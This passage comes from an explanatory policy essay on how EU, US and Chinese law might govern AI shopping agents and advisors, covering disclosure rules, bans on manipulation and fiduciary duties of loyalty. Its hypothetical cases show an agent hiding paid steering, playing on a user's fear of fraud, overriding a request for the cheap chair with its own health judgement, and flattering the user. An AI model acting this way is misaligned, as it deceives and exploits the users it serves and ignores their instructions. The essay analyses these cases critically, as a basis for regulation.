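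An agent that complies with Article 26 may still propose the $450 seller if it reveals the payment and the user agrees, whereas a loyal agent would have bought the item at $425. Legal 500 therefore overstates the clause when it calls it a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". It is more persuasive on the commercial effect, which it sums up as "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". If someone lets an agent handle 30 household purchases a month, an agent funded by subscriptions can make them all without interrupting the user, while one that takes a commission on each sale must interrupt 30 times. Many people use an agent to avoid such interruptions, so the rule gives providers a reason to find another source of income. ChatGPT Wallet, which at first takes no cut of purchases, would have an advantage over Muse if Meta charged its planned fee in Europe.

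If providers keep their commissions anyway, users may start to ignore the notices. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the Act's rules could turn into the new cookie banner, and requests to confirm conflicted purchases clearly carry the same risk. If every seller paid the same commission, users would see a notice at every purchase, however little reason the provider had to prefer one seller. They might then have stopped reading the notices by the time one disclosed an exclusive deal. Users could tell the two situations apart if each notice gave the amount of the commission and stated whether the other seller would have paid one too.

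In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves users with too much responsibility. A supporter of disclosure can answer that autonomy involves responsibility, and that a state that decides for users respects them no more than a company that does so. This answer works better for people who compare products themselves than for those who have delegated the comparison. People delegate tasks to an agent so that they can stop paying attention to them, but Article 26 relies on their attention to protect them from conflicts of interest.

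### When the Act could apply, and what breaches would cost

The Act is only a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. If the negotiations took a year and a half, providers would have to comply from around the middle of 2029. That could be too slow for users, since Muse attracted millions of them within weeks. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) nevertheless calls 12 months short, because many companies would have to redesign their interfaces.

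The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Member states had to write that directive into 27 sets of national law, whereas the Act is a regulation and would apply directly. The opening memorandum of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this change as a legal precondition for enforcing consumer law at EU level in certain cases. At present the Commission coordinates national authorities in consumer cases but cannot enforce these rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

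The new powers would let the Commission fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border infringements. For coordinated cases handled by national authorities, national law must set a maximum fine of at least 4 per cent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable. The UK's ceiling is higher, at 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. But according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a breach of the Act's digital fairness chapter, which includes Articles 26 and 27, would count as unfair in itself. An authority that caught an agent concealing a commission would not have to show that the user would otherwise have bought something else.

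The Commission estimates that its consumer package could save people up to €13.7 billion a year. That figure covers everything from dark patterns to subscription traps and includes the value of lost time, so it doesn't show what the rules on agents would achieve.

### Other disclosure rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and given no later than the first interaction, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* notes that it left Article 50 largely unchanged.

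The duty to disclose that a system is an AI has an exception for cases where this is obvious, as it is to someone who opens ChatGPT. The duty matters more to a shopper who mistakes a retailer's chatbot for a member of staff, or to a hotel clerk who gets a call from somebody's AI agent. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines present the rule as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. The rule does little about the $450 purchase, since an agent can disclose that it is an AI and still conceal who pays its provider.

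In the United States, the closest equivalent to the rule on double agents is the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which the agency revised in 2023. They explain how the general ban on deception applies to recommendations by celebrities, influencers and reviewers. Under the Guides, a recommender's connection to the seller must be disclosed clearly and conspicuously if it could affect how much weight people give the recommendation and the audience would not reasonably expect it. The Guides do not have the force of law, so the FTC would have to prove deception under the statute. How that statute extends to shopping assistants "remains to be clarified", according to *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024).

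The same principle applies to AI advisors, since a person who thinks an assistant is giving an independent view would want to know that a seller is paying for it. But because the test depends on what people reasonably expect, a provider can argue that it no longer has anything to disclose if commissions become so common that everyone assumes an assistant takes them. Article 26 has no such test in Legal 500's account, where any payment for proposing a contract triggers the notice.

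Colorado replaced a more ambitious AI law with one focused on disclosure. The 2024 law would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems and required them to assess the systems' effects every year, but the state repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Its main requirements concern transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

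Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the attorney general must adopt rules by the same date to clarify what companies have to disclose. Legislators may find disclosure requirements easier to pass than a duty of care, but companies still fight them in court.

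Colorado's law would hardly affect personal advisors, however. It applies when automated tools materially influence consequential decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The law seems to be aimed at tools like the software a bank uses to reject a loan application, rather than an assistant that helps the applicant decide which bank to try. Buying a chair is not on its list. A similar record-keeping duty for advisors would still help regulators find hidden steering.

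### The chair under Article 26

Article 26 would prohibit the original $450 purchase, because the agent would have to disclose that the seller pays its provider, name the seller and the price, and wait for approval. A wary user might then search elsewhere and find the chair at $425, but a trusting or busy user would approve the purchase. The duty to disclose the payment does not require the agent to mention the cheaper offer. The CMA's guidance on comparison agents goes further, since it also covers the search and the ranking.

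With the tailored framing, the user would learn about any payment from the more expensive shop and might then discount the agent's warnings about the cheaper one. But they would not learn that the agent emphasized those warnings because they had once told it they feared fraud. The Act's separate ban on manipulative interfaces might cover such tailoring, depending on what counts as manipulation.

No one pays the agent to choose the healthier chair, so the user's protection depends on the confirmation setting. A user who confirms every contract can reject the chair, but cannot tell from the price and the seller's name that the agent put their back health ahead of saving money. A user who confirms only purchases above $500 will find out when the chair arrives. They could have told the agent always to buy the cheapest option, but few people think to rule out a favour they do not expect.

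Suppose a shopping agent tells a user that the chair they have chosen is an excellent pick. The purchase can still pass every test of disclosure and user control. The user knows that the agent is an AI, no merchant has paid for the recommendation, the price is correct, and the user gladly confirms the order because of the praise. The provider could warn users that its assistant tends to agree with people, but the same warning would appear beside good and bad chairs, so it wouldn't help users tell which praise was deserved.

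## The case for banning manipulative practices

Disclosure helps people who can still weigh what they learn. Supporters of bans argue that some techniques impair this ability, and that a user's agreement cannot excuse the technique that produced it. In the tailored framing, for example, the agent could admit that the $450 seller pays a commission and add that the money funds checks on sellers. A user who fears fraud might then trust the $450 offer more, and the provider would have used the disclosure of its conflict of interest to sell the chair.

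Users also can't easily notice the manipulation. Suppose a provider finds a wording that raises the share of shoppers who choose the $450 chair from 40 to 43 per cent. Among a million shoppers, that means 30,000 extra sales, which cost the buyers an extra $750,000 in total. All 430,000 people who bought the chair can give a sensible reason for their choice, but none can tell whether the wording changed it. They could hardly have consented to the effect, since only the provider's statistics reveal it.

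The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, makes a similar argument about unequal power. It says EU law should treat exploiting "digital asymmetry" as a breach of a trader's professional duties. Its first recommendation is a ban on "hostile and unfair design" that serves a provider's commercial interests at the expense of users' autonomy.

Bans can also be easier to enforce than general standards. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, but regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the practices have spread anyway. If the law bans a specific practice, the regulator only has to show that the company used it. Honest traders lose little, since a ban on false scarcity claims still lets a shop tell customers when it has only two chairs left.

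None of this justifies banning every influence that bypasses a person's deliberation. Someone may ask an assistant to nag them about exercise because they know nagging works on them, and their consent seems to make that acceptable. Legislators will find it difficult to define the bad techniques without including the ones people welcome.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU made the broadest attempt in its AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Point (a) of Article 5(1) forbids companies to sell or use an AI system if four elements are all present:

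- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour;
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

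Point (b) covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". A regulator still has to show material distortion and significant harm, but not that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

The European Commission published guidelines on these prohibitions on 4 February 2025. They do not bind courts (Pingen 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), but they are the best available guide to what the elements mean. Their examples under point (a) include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone, and "personalised manipulation", in which a system uses personal data or individual weaknesses to make its messages highly persuasive and seriously harms people as a result. Their example under point (b) is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits mentally disabled users to sell them expensive medical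 products.

Influence counts as distortion only if it goes beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Persuasion is likely to be lawful if the system operates transparently and respects individual autonomy. Recommendations based on a transparent algorithm and the user's stated preferences would normally pass. The test is partly circular, because it requires a system to respect autonomy without specifying how a company can tell whether it does. The transparency requirement is clearer, but it leaves the problem that bans were supposed to solve, since tailored framing may work even on a user who knows that the company earns a commission on the sale.

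Lawyers disagree about whether the guidelines require a company to intend harm. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says they require an intention to cause significant harm, and infers that manipulation for the user's own benefit might be permitted. An intent requirement is hard to reconcile with the Act. Point (a) covers techniques that have either the objective or the "effect" of distorting behaviour, and the recitals state that the provider need not intend the harm. The guidelines also give the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous amounts of exercise, although its provider meant to promote healthy living.

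The inference about benefit is sounder. In another of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission would allow this because it causes no significant harm. It would presumably also allow an agent to buy the healthier chair without explaining why. Article 5 therefore prohibits manipulation only when it causes certain harms.

The tailored framing could satisfy the first three elements of point (a). The agent uses the user's fear to make its message more persuasive, and the user picks an offer they would otherwise have passed over. But for most people a loss of $25 is not significant harm. A regulator might try adding up the losses. Losing $5 on each of 30 purchases a month costs a household $1,800 a year, and under the recitals harm can accumulate over time. The reference to harm suffered by a group might also let an authority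 count many users' losses together, though that reading is less certain. Point (b) fits less well because a fear of fraud is not an age, a disability or an economic situation, although it may accompany one, as when the user is 85 or has already lost their savings to a fraudster.

### Enforcement of the AI Act so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine under point (a) or (b), nearly two years after the ban began to apply. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In October 2026 the AI rules were only facing their first enforcement test, over incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

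Part of the delay is administrative. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office now covers prohibited practices as well as the developers of general-purpose models. But by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact. Meanwhile, some enforcement has relied on older law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for breaching data protection rules.

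The Act's newest prohibition is much simpler to apply than its ban on manipulation. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An investigator can establish what such a system produces by looking at the images, but enforcing the ban on manipulation requires establishing what somebody would have decided if the system had behaved differently.

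### Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act

European law on dark patterns requires less proof, because a regulator need not show significant harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair free and informed decisions. But it applies only to services that store what users post and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, and a private chat with an assistant does neither. Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. So even if a marketplace ran the shopping agent itself, a regulator would probably have to address the tailored framing under ordinary consumer law.

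Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would remove both limits. It would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. It would prohibit interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. Because the interface need only be "likely" to have these effects, a regulator would not have to find someone it had deceived.

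This general ban comes with a blacklist of ten practices, and traders could not defend any of them by arguing that nobody was harmed. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. The European Commission would also ban false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) described such practices as traps that keep users "clicking, spending and subscribed".

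The Commission could add practices to the list later without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this and would extend the power to the whole blacklist of unfair practices, including the parts unrelated to digital design. The obstacle is that the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, disputes are likely over whether a new outright ban is such an element. The outcome matters for AI advisors because the present list mostly covers tricks on web pages, and nobody knows yet which conversational tricks will become common.

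Article 10 would probably cover the agent's false praise of a choice, because the praise is likely to deceive the buyer even if no merchant paid for it. Disclosure rules miss this case. Tailored framing, in which the agent chooses true statements to play on a known fear, is harder to cover. None of the practices reported from the blacklist describes it, because the agent makes no false claim and hides no option. A regulator would have to rely on the general ban and argue that such framing amounts to manipulation.

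Two details of the proposal weaken that argument. Article 5(3) rewrites the test for vulnerable consumers to include any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues consider this progress because vulnerability can now arise from a person's circumstances, not just from belonging to a category such as the old. Domínguez de Olazábal objects to the high threshold. Being lonely, tired or short of money can make someone easier to pressure without impairing their judgement so gravely, and an ordinary fear of being cheated would probably not meet the threshold either.

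In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports, but the proposed Article 12 leaves it out. The remaining provisions protect minors and restrict the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. A record that someone worries about online fraud is not sensitive data of this kind, so the general ban would have come closer to covering the tailored framing than anything the Commission kept.

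### From buttons to conversation

Some dark patterns translate easily into conversation. An agent can falsely claim that there are "only two left", just as a web banner can. Adding a warranty to the order unless the customer objects works like a pre-ticked box, and asking three times whether they really want the cheaper chair is nagging. The final text could cover both media if it described these practices by what the trader does to the customer, without mentioning boxes or pop-ups.

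It is less clear whether a chatbot's reply is part of an "interface". The Digital Services Act defines an interface as any software, including websites and apps, and the same definition in the Digital Fairness Act would cover the chat window. A provider could argue that the window is the interface and the reply is content, just as a newspaper's website is an interface and its articles are not. But the provider shapes the replies through training and instructions, and the order, wording and omissions in a chat serve the same function as layout on a screen. Counting the reply as part of the interface better suits the rule's purpose, because otherwise a company could avoid Article 10 by replacing its buttons with an assistant.

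Even if the provider won, consumer law would still apply beyond the interface, because the general rules on misleading and aggressive practices, which the European Commission kept in its proposal, cover what a trader tells a customer in any medium. They cover undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer. A company that knows its customer's fears, and that the customer relies on for advice, may well hold such a position. But it would remain debatable whether emphasising true facts counts as pressure.

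The Digital Fairness Act would also be limited to commercial practices, so it would not normally cover bad advice about a divorce. Article 3(3) usefully extends its reach by treating continued use of a service as a decision that traders may not unfairly influence. If an assistant flattered an unhappy spouse to keep them talking, the Act could therefore cover the flattery even though nobody bought anything. The content of the advice would matter only if it was used to keep the customer.

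Manipulation is also harder to prove in a conversation than on a web page. Everyone who visits a page may see the same misleading button, and an inspector can take a screenshot of it. An assistant writes a new reply each time, and in a single transcript, a warning about the cheaper shop looks like sensible caution. The inspector would have to compare many conversations in which the user has mentioned a fear of fraud with many in which the user has not. If the warnings appeared mainly in the first group, and mainly when the more expensive shop paid a commission, that would be good evidence of a pattern that no individual user could see.

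### Laws on emotional reliance

The case for bans is especially clear for people who depend emotionally on a chatbot. They usually know that it is software, so reminding them changes little, and the provider can use their attachment to sell them things or keep them talking. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that two recent EU proposals are the first to put the term "addictive design" into operative legal text.

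The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would require providers of AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the duty would also apply to general conversational chatbots, and asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Tests before launch will not capture a year of daily conversations, so the duty would probably require monitoring users, which would mean more surveillance of children's private chats.

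The other is the Digital Fairness Act. The leaked draft covered AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction, according to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). For adults, however, Article 17 mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models, Domínguez de Olazábal reports. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred that users opt in. An off switch is a weak remedy for compulsion because it depends on the self-control that the feature is wearing down. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, likewise accuses the Commission of treating addictive mechanisms too gently.

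In the United States, California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. An operator must

- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services;
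- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law has no general ban on manipulation. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that might foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy, which is close to a legal definition of sycophancy. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might in practice stop minors from using these products at all.

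New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025, and protects both adults and children. Operators of AI companions must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Apart from the suicide protocol, this is a disclosure law, and the repeated notice is based on the assumption that people become attached because they forget they are talking to an AI.

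Neither state's law would affect the tailored framing. A pure shopping bot would probably be exempt, and a general assistant that qualifies as a companion could give every required notice on time and still emphasize the cheaper shop's short history.

China's measures on human-like AI services go further. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers must tell users they are dealing with an AI, prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. The measures also prohibit emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. If a companion chatbot recommended the $450 chair by playing on the user's fears, this rule would fit the tailored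 framing better than any of the American ones. It would not cover an ordinary shopping agent without emotional interaction. Officials would also have to judge which decisions are unreasonable, and paying $25 more to buy from a trusted seller might not count.

Illinois regulates the role an AI plays rather than the techniques it uses. Since August 2025, its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks and, with the client's written consent, for some supporting work such as analysing recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The state doesn't have to define manipulation, because it only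 needs to show that a company offered therapy. The law would not help the chair buyer, and it may not cover a general assistant that comforts an anxious user without calling it therapy.

### Are the bans too narrow?

Article 5 does not stop websites from using AI to trick users into spending money if the sums are too small to count as significant harm. News reports can make the ban sound stronger than this. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, for example, reported that websites could no longer use AI to trick users into spending money. Critics object that the harm threshold excludes most commercial manipulation, which makes money by taking a little from many people. The threshold is also the wrong test if manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, because they are wronged even when the purchase turns out to be a good one.

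Defenders of the threshold reply that Article 5, the most severe part of the AI Act, takes systems off the market, so it makes sense to reserve it for serious cases and leave the rest to consumer law. This is a fair answer for false statements and hidden payments, which consumer law already handles. But protection against true statements aimed at a known weakness would come mostly from the general ban in Article 10, which is still a proposal. EDRi (2026), the campaign network where Domínguez de Olazábal works, wanted an explicit ban on emotionally manipulative framing, which would have closed this gap more directly.

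### Or too vague?

Providers can make the opposite complaint about the general bans. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* noted during the Commission's consultation that EU law officially defined dark patterns only for online platforms. The Commission's working description referred to unfair practices that can influence consumers to take decisions "they would not have taken otherwise". Apart from the word "unfair", this describes any successful advice, such as persuading a user to see a doctor about a lump.

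Attempts to draw a sharper line between persuasion and manipulation tend to rule out too many acceptable kinds of influence. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* summarises the work of Théo Antunes, a legal researcher who reserves the word "persuasion" for convincing someone through logical reasoning and classes the other forms of AI influence as negative. But a good doctor may also speak warmly, mention a patient's grandchildren or show worry, and few patients would call that manipulation.

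The vagueness could also harm the users the bans are meant to protect. Some unknown shops are fraudulent, and a user who has been cheated before has good reason to want a warning. But an honest warning can use exactly the same words as a manipulative one. If a provider risked a heavy fine whenever a warning matched a user's fears, it might train its assistant to describe every shop in the same neutral tone.

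Supporters of bans can answer that courts already apply words like "unfair" and "deceptive" without precise definitions, and that the blacklist gives companies certainty about the most common tricks. They can also point to evidence outside the conversation, such as the provider's records. If these show that the provider tested warnings on anxious users and kept those that sold the most expensive chairs, its purpose is reasonably clear. But the provider has a good defence if it shows the same warning for every shop with few reviews, regardless of who pays the commission.

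That answer works less well when nobody chose the tactic. A system trained to increase sales may learn to mention fraud to nervous users without any employee having thought of it, so no internal document will show intent. Article 5 covers distorting effects as well as objectives, and Article 10 concerns what an interface is likely to do, so neither law necessarily requires a plan to manipulate. But relying less on intent means relying more on the distinction between manipulative effects and the effects of good advice, which the legislation does not define.

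## The case for a duty of loyalty to the user

A manipulative warning can use the same words as an honest one, which makes the two hard for courts to tell apart. A duty of loyalty would remove much of this difficulty because a court would look at whose interest the agent served. If an agent warned a user against one shop while a rival shop paid the agent's provider a commission, the commission would matter more than the wording of the warning.

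Supporters point out that people who rely on an advisor usually lack the expertise to check the advice. In an ordinary sale, the law lets each side pursue its own interest short of fraud and undue pressure, which is reasonable when the buyer can inspect the goods and walk away. Lawyers, trustees and investment advisers, however, are **fiduciaries**, who owe legal duties of loyalty and care because they hold power over affairs that someone else has entrusted to them. A client might never discover that a lawyer settled a case for too little to please a friend on the other side, so the law restricts conflicts of interest without requiring the client to prove that the advice was bad.

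The user in the $450 purchase is in much the same position as that client. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that disclosure helps only consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. A list of banned practices covers only the tricks that legislators have thought of. Loyalty is an open-ended standard, so it would also cover new ones.

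The duty is also more compatible with user autonomy than its protective tone might suggest. A loyal lawyer who thinks a client's aim is foolish can say so, but then either pursues it or withdraws. A client who delegates to such a lawyer is better able to act on their own reasons.

### Loyalty, care and confidentiality in the chair purchase

A fiduciary's duty of loyalty forbids profiting at the other person's expense or putting someone else's interests first. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on judgement exercised under such a conflict. Suppose two shops charge $450 for the same chair, and an AI agent secretly picks the one that pays it an $18 commission. The user has lost nothing, but a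 court could still order a disloyal fiduciary to hand over the $18. Consumer law mostly compensates losses, so a provider could answer a consumer claim by showing that the chair was good value, but this would be no defence to a breach of loyalty.

Care requires competence and diligence. An agent that had no deals but missed the $425 offer through a sloppy search would be loyal but careless. Confidentiality limits how the advisor may use what it learns. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare a shopping agent's provider to a lawyer who trades stocks on a client's information. The lawyer breaches the duty even if the client isn't harmed, and they would apply the same rule to a company that mines its users' purchases for competitive intelligence.

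These duties would change the four variants in different ways.

- *The disclosed deal.* Traditional fiduciary law often lets a client consent to a conflict of interest, provided they know the facts that matter. Someone who has heard about the commission but not about the $425 offer has not given informed consent in any useful sense. The agent would have to mention the cheaper offer, which Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act does not require.
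- *The tailored framing.* The user revealed their fear of fraud while seeking help. The agent may use it to help them, for example by checking the cheaper shop's refund policy. Using it to win a commission would breach both loyalty and confidentiality, even if every statement was true.
- *The healthier item.* Nobody profits, so there is no self-dealing. But a human agent must also follow instructions, and Lange adds a duty of good faith, which limits the grounds on which a fiduciary may act. A trustee who invests competently but chooses companies to suit her ideology breaches that duty. A provider whose view of healthy living overrides a request for a cheap chair is in a similar position.
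- *The praised choice.* An agent that had read the poor reviews and still called the chair excellent has failed in care. Lange treats users' satisfaction ratings as an imperfect guide to their interests, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the provider knows that the ratings reward flattery and leaves the fault alone because correcting it would reduce engagement.

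Supporters sometimes describe fiduciary law as stricter than it is. Owens and Law (2026) write in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that an estate agent cannot represent both the buyer and the seller, but many US states allow this if both consent. To forbid conflicted advice even when the user agrees, legislators would have to write a stricter rule than the one that binds many human agents.

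### Information fiduciaries and their critics

TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces the idea that technology companies should owe these duties back to Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor who argued in 2001 that some online services have all the elements of a fiduciary relationship with their users. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the best-known version. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, Balkin and Zittrain (2016) asked why Google and Facebook could use people's information for their own interests when doctors and lawyers may not. They also worried about advice, because a company's answers could be "inconspicuously warped" by its relationships with people who have money or governments with agendas.

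One proposal was a voluntary bargain in which a company could accept the status of "information fiduciary", with duties that included fair dealing and data security, and in return federal law would override many of the state rules it otherwise had to follow. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) sets out duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty that would also bind anyone the company passed the data to. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) describes a broader version, in which companies would owe loyalty to people who trust them with their online experiences as well as their data.

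Khan and Pozen gave the most influential reply in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors owe duties to their company and its shareholders, and most large US technology companies were incorporated in Delaware, where courts take those duties seriously. A company that earns its money by watching users and selling advertisers access to them would have to give up much of its income to put users first. Khan and Pozen concluded that a duty of loyalty to users would either undercut what directors owe shareholders or require very little. They also feared that calling Facebook a fiduciary would make legislators complacent about its market power and lead them to abandon stronger regulation.

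Balkin answered that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so complying with a statutory duty to users would no more betray shareholders than obeying a limit on pollution. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) also defends the model against Khan and Pozen. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to health care and finance, where companies with shareholders also owe patients and clients fiduciary duties that sometimes take priority.

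This answers the legal objection well but leaves most of the commercial one unanswered. A hospital can prosper by treating patients well, whereas a company that sells influence over its users' choices loses revenue whenever it is loyal to them. Lange addresses this more directly by borrowing a rule from fiduciary law, under which a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, neutralise it if not, and otherwise stop the conflicted activity. Under that rule, a company that cannot be both loyal and profitable has to change its business. Khan and Pozen's description of Facebook would then be a reason to apply the duty, but also a reason to expect the company to fight it.

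Their worry about complacency is harder to answer. Even if Muse never took a commission and always found the best chair, Meta would still greatly influence which sellers millions of people discover, and loyalty to each user would not change that. Lange accepts the point and offers his account as a complement to regulation and competition policy, but a legislature with little time for technology may not pass both.

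### Why AI advisors may fit better than platforms

A social network fits poorly into the role of fiduciary because people use it for many purposes, few of which involve asking the company to decide something for them. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that this is why the earlier proposal to treat platforms as fiduciaries failed. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation and a vulnerability that comes from trust, and platforms lacked all three. Companies now cultivate these features by marketing AI systems as advisors, therapists, agents and companions.

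Marks argues that whether the duties arise depends on how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. Users may reasonably expect less of an AI doctor than of a human one. But an AI system can help create the duty by what it says, which no earlier tool could do. If a shopping agent tells its user "I'll find you the best deal", the company that deployed it would be responsible for the trust that follows. Marks would bar that company from self-dealing, taking kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance. The company could not use standard terms of service to avoid these duties, since it would then be inviting trust while disclaiming responsibility for it.

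Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, reaches a similar conclusion from how the systems are designed. Unlike a hammer, which owes nobody loyalty, AI assistants present themselves as attentive and knowledgeable and adapt their guidance to the user's psychology. Erickson would place the duty on the companies that design and deploy them. He also extends conflicts of interest beyond sales. If someone asks Grok about Elon Musk, whose company makes it, the assistant could remind them that it is unlikely to be neutral.

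Marks's test works best for specialised systems. ChatGPT and Muse have no single defined purpose, and people ask them about chairs, rashes and divorces. In this they resemble the platforms that he thinks fell outside fiduciary law. To account for this, he places systems on a spectrum, from those that companies market for a traditional fiduciary role to those that users credit with an authority never claimed for them. Lange is more willing to include general-purpose assistants. He looks for an express or implied undertaking to act in the user's interest, and thinks one normally exists when someone has used an assistant for months and entrusted it with personal details.

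The test handles one common case sensibly. Nobody expects a human shop assistant to send customers to a cheaper shop across the road, so Walmart's Sparky, which presents itself as Walmart's assistant, should owe its users less than an agent that claims to search the whole market for them. But a test based on self-presentation also rewards companies for modest wording. A provider could stop calling its product an advisor and add a disclaimer that it isn't financial advice, while users relied on it as before. Courts would have to give considerable weight to users' actual reliance to prevent that.

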